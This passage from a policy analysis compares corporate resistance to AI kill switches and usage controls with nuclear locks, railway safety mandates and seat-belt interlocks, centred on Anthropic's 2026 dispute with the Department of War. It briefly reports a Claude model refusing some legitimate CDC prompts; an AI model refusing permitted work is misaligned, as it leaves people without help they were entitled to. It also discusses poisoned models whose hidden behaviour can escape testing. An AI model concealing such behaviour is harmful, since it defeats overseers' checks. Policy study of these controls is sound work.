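P3 concerns an absent or mistaken key-holder. In this case a developer openly complained of a mistaken key-holder, which had not happened in the disputes over proposed laws. Anthropic mainly argued that officials had misjudged a minor finding. It had no reason to fear an absent key-holder, since its staff were meeting officials almost daily. A company in Anthropic's position would probably call any such order a mistake, but Anthropic backed its claim with tests that others could repeat.

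The case fits P4 less well. P4 is the prediction that operators will ask for trials, delay and exemptions, and accepting a control on the government's schedule and scope would count against it. Anthropic let the informal deadline pass, but it obeyed the legal order the same evening and went beyond its scope by cutting off Americans too. It sought changes only afterwards, and the partial return of Mythos 5 was in effect an exemption. Feaver's theory, in which compliance depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, explains the difference from the armed services. Nobody routinely checked whether a bomb in Europe had its lock, but anyone could see whether Fable 5 was running, so detection was almost certain, and the penalties included prosecution.

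This case tests P6, the claim that resistance falls when deployment requires the lock. The nuclear record offers no such test because the US resumed shipping warheads to Europe before the locks were ready. In the AI case, the government held back deployment until it had an agreement. Anthropic then built a filter to block behaviour it still considered routine defensive work, and promised officials earlier access to its models. OpenAI also accepted a restricted launch, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Jerusalem Post.

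Both companies behaved roughly as P6 predicts, but this supports P6 only modestly. Anthropic was preparing to go public and was already in another dispute with the government, so it had unusual reasons to settle. Before the order arrived, it had also favoured giving the government power to block releases. It eventually accepted closer inspection, which is easier to live with than a permanent lock that someone else controls.

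## What happened when the military used AI under a supplier's restrictions?

The closest AI counterpart to the argument over nuclear locks is a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The US military was again the operator, but this time a private supplier set the restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for two purposes. Within a week the department formally declared the company a supply chain risk. By December one federal court had struck down that decision, and another had upheld a parallel decision made under a different law.

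### What the contract ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. TechSpot reported that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran.

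Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

For about two years the department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

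### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

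Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms from 4 December to 4 March. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

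Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

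Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. According to The Jerusalem Post, no American company had publicly received this designation before, because the law behind it was meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage.

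### The department's case

The department's most practical argument was that a force cannot depend on a tool its supplier might take away. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company felt the military had crossed one of its "redlines". He later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. A commander facing incoming missiles would not want to wait for that permission.

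Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the department's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and before the designation Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it. Still, an officer could reasonably have wondered what would happen the next time an executive had doubts.

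The argument from democracy is that voters choose a president and a Congress, who decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, so a supplier that adds its own prohibitions replaces their judgement with its own. This argument doesn't depend on any technical risk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeal, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that it can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

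Somebody would also have to interpret the two prohibitions and decide, for example, whether an air-defence system that fires faster than a person can react counts as lethal autonomous warfare. If the company decides, it has a say in which weapons the country can use. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The limits therefore seem to have little practical effect, but the department could still object to letting a supplier set them.

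### Anthropic's case

Amodei justified the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could have such grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

If the government can lawfully buy or gather many scattered records about people, a model could read them and assemble profiles of millions of people, which nobody had time to do before. Every step might be lawful even if Congress had never considered the result. "All lawful uses" would then protect people only as well as laws written before the technology existed. A Pentagon official had answered that the military issues only lawful orders, according to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI*. But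 this doesn't address Anthropic's point that the law itself might allow too much.

Anthropic also said the limits reflected its values, and told the court that removing them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But it did not claim a right to remain the military's supplier. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

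### A promise, a refusal and a switch

Michael's memorandum called the usage terms an "operational veto". Whether a supplier can veto anything during an operation depends on what kind of control it has.

The contract term depended on the department's obedience, like the standing orders in Europe before the locks arrived. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the department's systems, so Claude would have kept answering if the department had broken the term. Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have found out.

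A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and these refusals work without anyone monitoring the model. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Of these controls, a trained refusal is the closest to a usage lock, because it blocks some uses by default. But no code unlocks the model, so a soldier whose legitimate request is refused can't ask headquarters for one.

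Anthropic gave evidence that it had no kill switch, meaning a way to shut off a model remotely, for the models on the department's systems. It said that once it had delivered a model to the department or a contractor, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. A deployed model did not change by itself, and to update it Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before anyone used it. The government did not dispute this in Lin's court. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off two other models for all customers in one evening, which it could do because it controlled access to them.

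| Control | How it works | If the military tries a prohibited use | Did Anthropic have it over the department's Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | Claude may still do the task, and any legal dispute comes later | Yes, for two uses |
| Trained refusal | The model declines some requests | The request fails, and nobody can unlock it on the spot | Probably to some extent, through training |
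| Remote shut-off | The supplier cuts off access | The model stops for every task | No |

The department's position changed as this became clear. On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was arguing that real-time access was not its true concern and that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model, one with hidden harmful behaviour.

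A poisoned model is a real technical possibility, and testing would not necessarily reveal it. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of realistic requests, then *n* independent tests will catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 5,000 tests, the department would have a 99.3% chance of catching behaviour that appears once in 1,000 requests, but only a 0.5% chance if it appears once in a million. If the behaviour depended on a wartime situation that the testers never simulated, extra tests of other situations would not reveal it.

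But this danger comes with any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. It argued that Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted it. The department offered no evidence that Anthropic had ever sabotaged anything or planned to.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two laws. Lawfare explains that disputes under each law go to a different court.

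| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the designation |
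| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won on most claims | 25 September: Anthropic lost, 2–1 |
| What came next | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The Washington court based its early decision on the balance of harms. Its judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

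In August, Lin ruled against the government on both the law and the facts. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department had also skipped required steps, including telling Congress what milder measures it had considered. Its lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties with the company.

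Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say "I think we are very close here". If officials had believed that Anthropic might sabotage the military's software, they would have been unlikely to be finalising a contract with it. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

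The Washington court ruled the other way four weeks later, under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the law. The majority found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

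The courts disagreed about why the department acted. If it acted because Anthropic kept its restrictions, the case is an example of an operator resisting an outside control, but if it was responding to Anthropic's public criticism, the case is more useful as evidence about retaliation. There is some evidence for both motives. The restrictions had existed for two years without trouble, and the threat of a designation came only after the argument reached the press, which suggests retaliation. But there would have been no argument if Anthropic had accepted the new terms.

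In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. Anthropic warns in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

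At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won against one designation and lost against the other, but the practical result favoured the department. A government lawyer had said the department meant to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, and even Lin's ruling did not require it to keep them. Other federal agencies were still using the company's models, including Mythos, in late August.

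### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order was meant to put the same "any lawful use" language into every supplier's contract. At the February meeting, he said many suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

There is less public evidence about OpenAI's terms. In an internal memorandum published by a news site, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his memo is weak evidence of how well the layer works, but it does suggest that OpenAI had not handed over a model without safeguards. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in a court brief, in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's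 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" gives up only its contractual restrictions. Training may still make its model refuse some requests, and if the supplier runs the model on its own servers, it may be able to shut it off. The department could therefore be more exposed to a supplier with permissive terms than it was to Anthropic, which had strict terms but could not shut its model off. To compare suppliers, an outsider would need to know what each contract allows, where each model runs, and who can change what it refuses.

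### A company in the president's place

In 1962 General Lemnitzer feared that a lock would leave American forces disarmed when they needed their weapons, and Michael expressed almost the same fear about Claude in the memorandum. The Pentagon official's assurance about lawful orders also resembles the one the Joint Staff gave the White House in 1962.

The main difference is who would control the lock. The authority behind a PAL code came from the president, the lawful commander of the armed forces, so an officer who objected to the lock was objecting to control by his own superiors. Anthropic is unelected and outside the chain of command. If it had been able to switch Claude off during a battle, the department would have had a much better reason to resist than the generals did.

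But Anthropic had no such ability and never claimed command; it was a supplier that set conditions on its sales. Unlike the services in 1962, which could not choose a different president, the department could switch suppliers, and Anthropic offered to help it do so. The argument about legitimacy therefore justifies refusing Anthropic's terms and buying elsewhere, but it is a much weaker justification for branding the company a security risk or telling thousands of contractors to stop dealing with it.

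The argument about legitimacy also weakens the department's case in one respect. Courts rarely review a military operation before it happens, so in practice "all lawful uses" leaves the department and its lawyers to judge most uses of Claude themselves. The Joint Chiefs took a similar position in 1961, when they treated the weighing of law and politics as mainly a military judgement. Congress would be a more legitimate key-holder than either the company or the department, and it could write limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons into law.

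If Congress imposed the same two limits, the department's response would be a good test of its motives, because a department that objected only to control by a company should accept them. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that it would accept them readily, since the services resisted a lock that came from the president. Military opinion varies, though. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and in October Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, joined other former national security officials in urging the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

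### How the predictions fared

P1 is the prediction that operators will present their objections as concerns about reliability even when independence is at stake. In public, the department openly claimed independence when Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Officials emphasized reliability in Michael's memorandum and in court, where the law required them to show a risk to military systems. When the evidence contradicted the claim about a remote shut-off, the department cited another technical danger and kept its objection. P1 therefore fails to predict the department's public argument, though it describes the legal case well. Hegseth could speak more bluntly than the generals of 1962 because he was defying a company rather than his own commander-in-chief.

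The case moderately supports P2, that operators most strongly resist controls on their own assets. The administration rejected a supplier's limits on its own use of Claude, yet in June it limited other people's use of Anthropic's models. Different departments made the two decisions, and officials could fairly argue that an elected government is entitled to restrict a company but not the other way around. A government acting on that argument would still behave as P2 predicts.

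Both fears in P3, that the key-holder would be absent or mistaken, were present. The call for permission in real time might have gone unanswered, and the warning about a mid-operation shut-off implied that Anthropic might make the wrong decision. But these fears may not have been central. The department kept fighting after it had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and Hegseth's complaint about a veto would apply even to a supplier that was always reachable and never made a mistake. The department also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling it an unacceptable risk, which suggests that it worried more about suddenly losing a useful tool than about what Anthropic might do with it.

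## Where do commercial incentives change the prediction?

Commercial incentives should make an AI company fight an outside control more openly than an armed service would, and mostly before the control becomes law. Once a lawful order arrives, the same incentives usually give the company reason to obey quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The six predictions are based on armed services, which have no customers or shareholders and can't sue the president, so P4 (on delay), P5 (on nominal compliance) and P6 (on deployment) need changes before they apply to companies.

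### What a company can lose

Unlike a missile unit that cannot fire, an AI company loses sales as soon as its model stops, while many of its costs continue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026 and had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, although it held enough cash, short-term investments and available credit ($146.6 billion) to survive a long interruption.

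A short interruption can cause a lasting loss when a company has rivals, because customers who switch suppliers may not come back. A company therefore stands to lose more from an order that stops it alone than from one that stops every supplier. After the June order, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might drift towards suppliers in their own countries, though it said Europe had no real alternative. It also suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

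Competition also affects which controls a company will fight hardest. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic claims in its share prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company that believes its survival depends on recursive self-improvement has more reason to oppose California's proposed cap on it than to oppose an off switch that officials might never use.

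Legal liability is another concern that missile crews did not have. The chairman of the Surface Transportation Board (2015), which regulates US railway service, listed what railways would consider before running trains without a required safety system. His list included insurance, lawsuits, fines, market share and the permanent loss of customers' goodwill. People harmed by an AI model might sue the company for stopping it too late, and customers might sue the company for stopping it without good reason.

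Investors dislike an order that cuts revenue, but also a long fight with the government. Business Standard reported that Anthropic had to warn prospective shareholders that its dispute with the Pentagon might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions". FutureSearch estimated that lifting the June controls brought forward its worst-case date for Anthropic's share sale from April 2028 into 2027. An analyst told Fortune that Anthropic hurt itself most by getting into such a battle. Investors may also have interests of their own. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, yet its report of the jailbreak helped bring about the order.

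### How a company can fight

An officer who disliked Kennedy's order could argue inside the Pentagon, testify when Congress asked him to, or move slowly. A company can resist much more publicly, by lobbying legislators, paying for advertising, supporting candidates or suing the government, as Anthropic did over the supply-chain designation. These options make its resistance easier to see and give it less reason to evade a control in secret, since it may be able to win an exemption openly.

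A company can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI did in a version of this threat against California's bill in 2024. Publishing a model's weights is a more effective way to escape control, because no government can recall every copy. But a company that makes its money by selling access to its model would be giving away its main product. The threat to publish is more believable from a company that earns its money elsewhere and uses free models to attract customers to its other services.

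Finally, a company has no commander-in-chief who can order it to install a lock. An officer who refused would have disobeyed his lawful superior, but a company may insist that the government cite a law. Its managers answer to a board and to shareholders, whose wishes depend on how the company is organised. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake will be able to elect most of the directors, and the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to stockholders. Anthropic's leaders may therefore be freer than most to accept an expensive control, or to refuse one on principle, so the company is an uncertain guide to how its competitors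 would act.

### Why a company might welcome a control

The most direct commercial benefit is customer trust. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network predicted, in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that developers who can shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". This is plausible for a switch that the supplier or the customer controls, since a bank would want to be able to stop an agent making bad payments. A government-controlled switch may have the opposite effect. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns organisations that a shutdown could disrupt their daily work and advises them to have a plan ready.

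A law can also limit liability by letting a company use its compliance as a defence in court. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such protection. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives does exempt non-public information that companies submit under it from freedom-of-information requests, but that is a small benefit compared with protection from lawsuits.

Companies that sell across the United States would also rather follow one federal rule than fifty state rules. The Kill Switch Act would not give them this either, because it has no clause overriding state law. A developer might have to report incidents to the federal government by one deadline and to California by a much shorter one. The Senate draft that would override state laws gives companies more reason to accept federal control, even though it would let the federal government block a model's release.

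A control may also benefit the largest companies by protecting them from smaller competitors. If every company has to pay the same fixed cost, the largest can spread it over more sales. The Kill Switch Act largely removes this motive for supporting a control because it leaves out smaller companies. A large developer that lobbied to extend the Act to them would probably want to limit competition as well as improve safety.

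### Would a fine of $20 million a day matter?

The top fine under the Kill Switch Act, for defying an emergency order, is $20 million a day. The third quarter has 92 days, so Anthropic's revenue was

$17 billion ÷ 92 = about $185 million a day,

or roughly nine times the fine. If the company lost all its revenue by obeying, and a fine was the only penalty for disobeying, it would save money by keeping its models running and paying.

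An order might cover only one model and so stop only part of a developer's revenue. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that the June order left Claude Opus 4.8 running. The table shows how the comparison changes with the share of revenue that an order stops.

| Share of revenue stopped | Revenue lost per day | Compared with the top fine |
|---|---|---|
| All | $185 million | 9.2 times as large |
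| Half | $92 million | 4.6 times as large |
| A quarter | $46 million | 2.3 times as large |
| A tenth | $18.5 million | Slightly smaller |
| A twentieth | $9 million | Less than half |

The fine equals the cost of complying when an order stops about 11% of a company's revenue. If a model earns a tenth of revenue, paying the fine costs more than withdrawing the model, even without counting customers who would switch to the company's older models. The fine therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as an order affects more of the company's revenue.

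Revenue also overstates what a company loses, because a model that isn't running uses less computing power. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter. If it could avoid all the costs counted in that margin during a complete shutdown, it would lose only about $28 million a day. It could not avoid most of them at short notice, so the actual loss would be between $28 million and $185 million a day, which exceeds the fine even at the low end.

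The threat of a court order matters more than the fine. If the Secretary of Homeland Security believes a company is violating the Act, the Secretary can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal judge for "appropriate relief". This presumably includes an order to shut the system down. A company that ignored the order could face much heavier penalties for contempt, and its defiance would also alarm customers and investors. If the model then caused a disaster, the company would have to explain in court why it had kept the model running.

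The calculation is more useful for predicting what companies will do before a law passes. Reconsideration under the bill could take seven days, and a complete shutdown for that long would cost Anthropic up to $1.3 billion in revenue. The company could afford this, but it could justify spending a great deal on lobbying for narrower triggers or a faster review.

A fixed fine also deters a company less as it grows. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or about $15 million a day, so the same $20 million fine would then have exceeded a day's revenue. For the smallest company the bill covers, it is nearly 15 days' revenue from the technology. Lawmakers could make the fine affect all companies equally by setting it as a share of revenue.

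### Positive train control: five years late, then complete

American railways offer a long record of how companies respond to an expensive safety mandate. Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train if its driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. It links computers on locomotives by radio with trackside equipment and dispatch offices. In September 2008 a commuter train collided with a freight train in the Chatsworth neighbourhood of Los Angeles, killing 25 people. About five weeks later, Congress required PTC by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic materials.

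The industry argued that it needed more time, not that the government had no right to impose the system. Edward Hamberger, president of the Association of American Railroads, told a Senate committee that much of the technology had not existed when Congress passed the law. He warned of "many potential failure points" and asked for at least three more years, with flexibility beyond that, and a delay in penalties until testing was complete (Hamberger, 2013).

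In a letter to the committee's chairman, James Squires, chief executive of the freight railway Norfolk Southern, more bluntly called the deadline "arbitrary" (Squires, 2015). He cited government figures showing that PTC would cost 22 times what it saved in safety benefits, and accident statistics suggesting that it would not have prevented 98% of reported accidents. These averages are a poor guide to the rare disasters that led Congress to act. Four months before Squires wrote, a speeding Amtrak train crashed in Philadelphia on track where PTC was not yet working, killing eight people. Federal investigators said that PTC would have prevented the crash.

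Independent evidence supported the claim that railways needed more time. *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covered 29 railways. Twenty expected to finish between one and five years late, and three could not give a date. PTC had more than 20 major components, many of them new, and laboratory tests in the previous year had found two safety-critical defects in the software on locomotives. The government caused some of the delay. According to Squires, the Federal Communications Commission stopped railways from putting up antenna poles for 13 months while it worked out how to review the poles' effect on historic sites.

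The industry also seems to have been honest about the cost. In 2013 Hamberger estimated the cost to freight railways at around $8 billion. The largest of them eventually spent nearly $11.5 billion, according to the Association of American Railroads' *America’s Railroads Meet PTC Mandate, Look to the Future* (2020). That was about $214,000 for each mile of their track that needed the system.

But the railways could also threaten to withdraw service, a threat no general could make. Squires wrote that Norfolk Southern was considering a lawsuit and might stop carrying toxic chemicals and hosting passenger trains from 1 January 2016. BNSF, another large railway, told the Surface Transportation Board that there might be no trains at all on its lines that required PTC. Squires presented such a shutdown as the only complete protection against fines and lawsuits. Regulators could fine a railway $15,000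 to $25,000 for a locomotive without PTC, for each violation and each day. If they had counted all 3,400 locomotives that Norfolk Southern had to equip, even the lower fine would have come to $51 million a day. The Kill Switch Act's fine, by contrast, doesn't rise with the number of machines or users.

Congress gave way seven weeks after Squires's letter. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation* explains that a law of 29 October 2015 moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. This was close to what Hamberger had requested in 2013. The industry had already won exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* reports that regulators dropped the requirement on some lines that would no longer carry passengers or toxic materials. Lawmakers had expected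 this change to remove about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles.

On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was working on all 57,536 required miles. The agency had certified that each system met the technical requirements. The government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. Like the extra money for the early PALs, this funding probably made the mandate easier to accept. The railways' association now presents PTC as a basis for running trains more efficiently.

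The mandate also burdened small railways more than large ones. Some small railways told GAO that they struggled to find suppliers, and one could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railway intervened. The Congressional Research Service noted that PTC could become a barrier to new competitors. But the large railways asked for delays, which suggests that they did not want the mandate as a way to keep competitors out.

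Positive train control (PTC) is an imperfect comparison for an AI kill switch because it has no outside key-holder. The railway's own equipment stops the train, following rules that a regulator has approved. The case shows how companies respond when they must install expensive equipment, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an official who could stop their business by sending a letter.

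### The seat-belt interlock: drivers against the lock

The seat-belt interlock failed much faster. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required it on all 1974-model cars from 15 August 1973. The engine would start only if the driver was seated and the front belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. The interlock was a usage lock in the strict sense, though the driver could open it by buckling up. Drivers had commonly silenced earlier reminders by tucking a fastened belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it, and engineers hoped the interlock would defeat both tricks.

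The rules let carmakers choose between automatic restraints and seat-belt interlocks, and the industry chose interlocks, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). The resistance that ended the requirement came mainly from drivers, who wrote to Congress in large numbers. Some had good reason to complain, because luggage or groceries on the passenger seat could stop a car from starting, as The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* explains. Many drivers bypassed the lock, in some cars by unplugging it. By the spring of 1974 someone was selling a device to defeat it, as a letter from NHTSA's lawyer shows (Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS Interpretation*).

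Congress banned the interlock requirement on 27 October 1974, a little over 14 months after it took effect. Under the ban (U.S. Code, 2009), a federal standard could not require or allow a carmaker to comply by using an interlock. The backlash also removed a milder measure, because the ban covered warning buzzers that lasted longer than eight seconds. Owners of existing cars could have their interlocks disconnected. When Chrysler suggested that federal rules made this too complicated, NHTSA told Senator Thomas Eagleton that it had no rules on disconnecting them.

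Decades later, in 2004, the law still prevented NHTSA from requiring stronger reminders, even though only 75% of Americans wore seat belts, compared with 90% to 95% in Canada, Australia and several northern European countries, according to the National Academies. A 2012 law let carmakers use interlocks to meet federal standards.

### Which AI controls resemble each?

The two mandates burdened different people. PTC cost railways billions of dollars, but passengers hardly noticed it, and the railways installed it after asking for more time. The interlock affected millions of drivers every time they started their cars, and drivers disabled it and got the law repealed.

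Chip locks look most like PTC. They need new hardware, secure communications and agreement among many companies. Most people who use an AI model would never see the locks, though frequent false stops could make them visible to everyone who relied on the chips. If Congress required a keep-alive signal, chipmakers and data centres would probably ask for years of delay, and some of their technical reasons would be sound. Location checks are simpler and should take less time to introduce.

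Rules that make developers test their systems or demonstrate a shutdown also resemble PTC, but companies would have a weaker case for delay because a developer that hosts its own model can already cut off users, as Anthropic did in June. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced on 15 September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents, according to McEachran. Writing standards usually gives companies another chance to influence the timetable and the details.

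The closest AI counterparts to the interlock are controls that interrupt ordinary users, such as filters that refuse some requests or checks on a user's nationality. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter wrongly blocks one request in 10,000 and that 100 million people each make ten requests a day. The filter would then wrongly refuse 100,000 requests a day. Each refusal is a small nuisance, but together they would give many people a reason to complain or look for a way around the filter. Unlike drivers, AI users can also switch to a model without the filter, including one that runs on their own computer.

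Resistance to a kill switch could resemble resistance to positive train control (PTC) at first and to the seat-belt interlock later. Installing the switch would burden only the company. Users would notice nothing until officials ordered a broad shutdown, when everyone who relied on the model would lose it at once. The press release for the Kill Switch Act cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI, but those voters had not yet lost a tool they used at work. If the first broad shutdown proved to be a mistake, Congress might respond as it did to the interlock in 1974 and ban gentler controls too.

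### P4 to P6, revised for companies

These revisions rest on two American transport mandates and the AI disputes of 2024 to 2026, so they are tentative.

**The revised P4 is that companies openly ask for delay and exemptions, and may threaten to withdraw a service, but usually obey once a specific order has legal force.** The railways asked for delay and exemptions for years, and Anthropic obeyed the June order before negotiating its way out. The support is strong for expensive equipment and weaker for shutdown orders, of which the June order is the only clear example. A company would count against this prediction if it accepted a costly mandate on the original schedule without asking for changes, or kept a model running despite a lawful order to shut it down.

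**Under the revised P5, nominal compliance is most likely when a switch sits unused or when users can bypass a control themselves.** PTC runs every day and regulators certified it, so a railway would have found it hard to install a system that did nothing. The interlock was also used daily, but drivers wanted to disable it and could. An unrehearsed kill switch gets neither daily use nor regular inspection to keep it working. Companies do have a reason to maintain one that the military services lacked, since a public failure could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The revised prediction would be wrong if unrehearsed switches usually worked when officials first needed them, or if companies often faked controls that regulators tested regularly.

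**P6, revised: resistance falls when a company cannot sell a product without the control, provided that the government is willing to do without the product.** In June, Washington could keep Fable 5 off the market because few customers depended on it yet. In 2015 it was unwilling to let the railways stop, so it moved the deadline. A control should therefore be easier to impose before a model's release than after hospitals and power companies have built the model into their work. An approval rule for new models has this advantage, but a shutdown order against an established model may not. The prediction would be weaker if a developer abandoned a valuable new model to avoid a control, or if a company threatened to stop an essential service and gave way when the government held firm.
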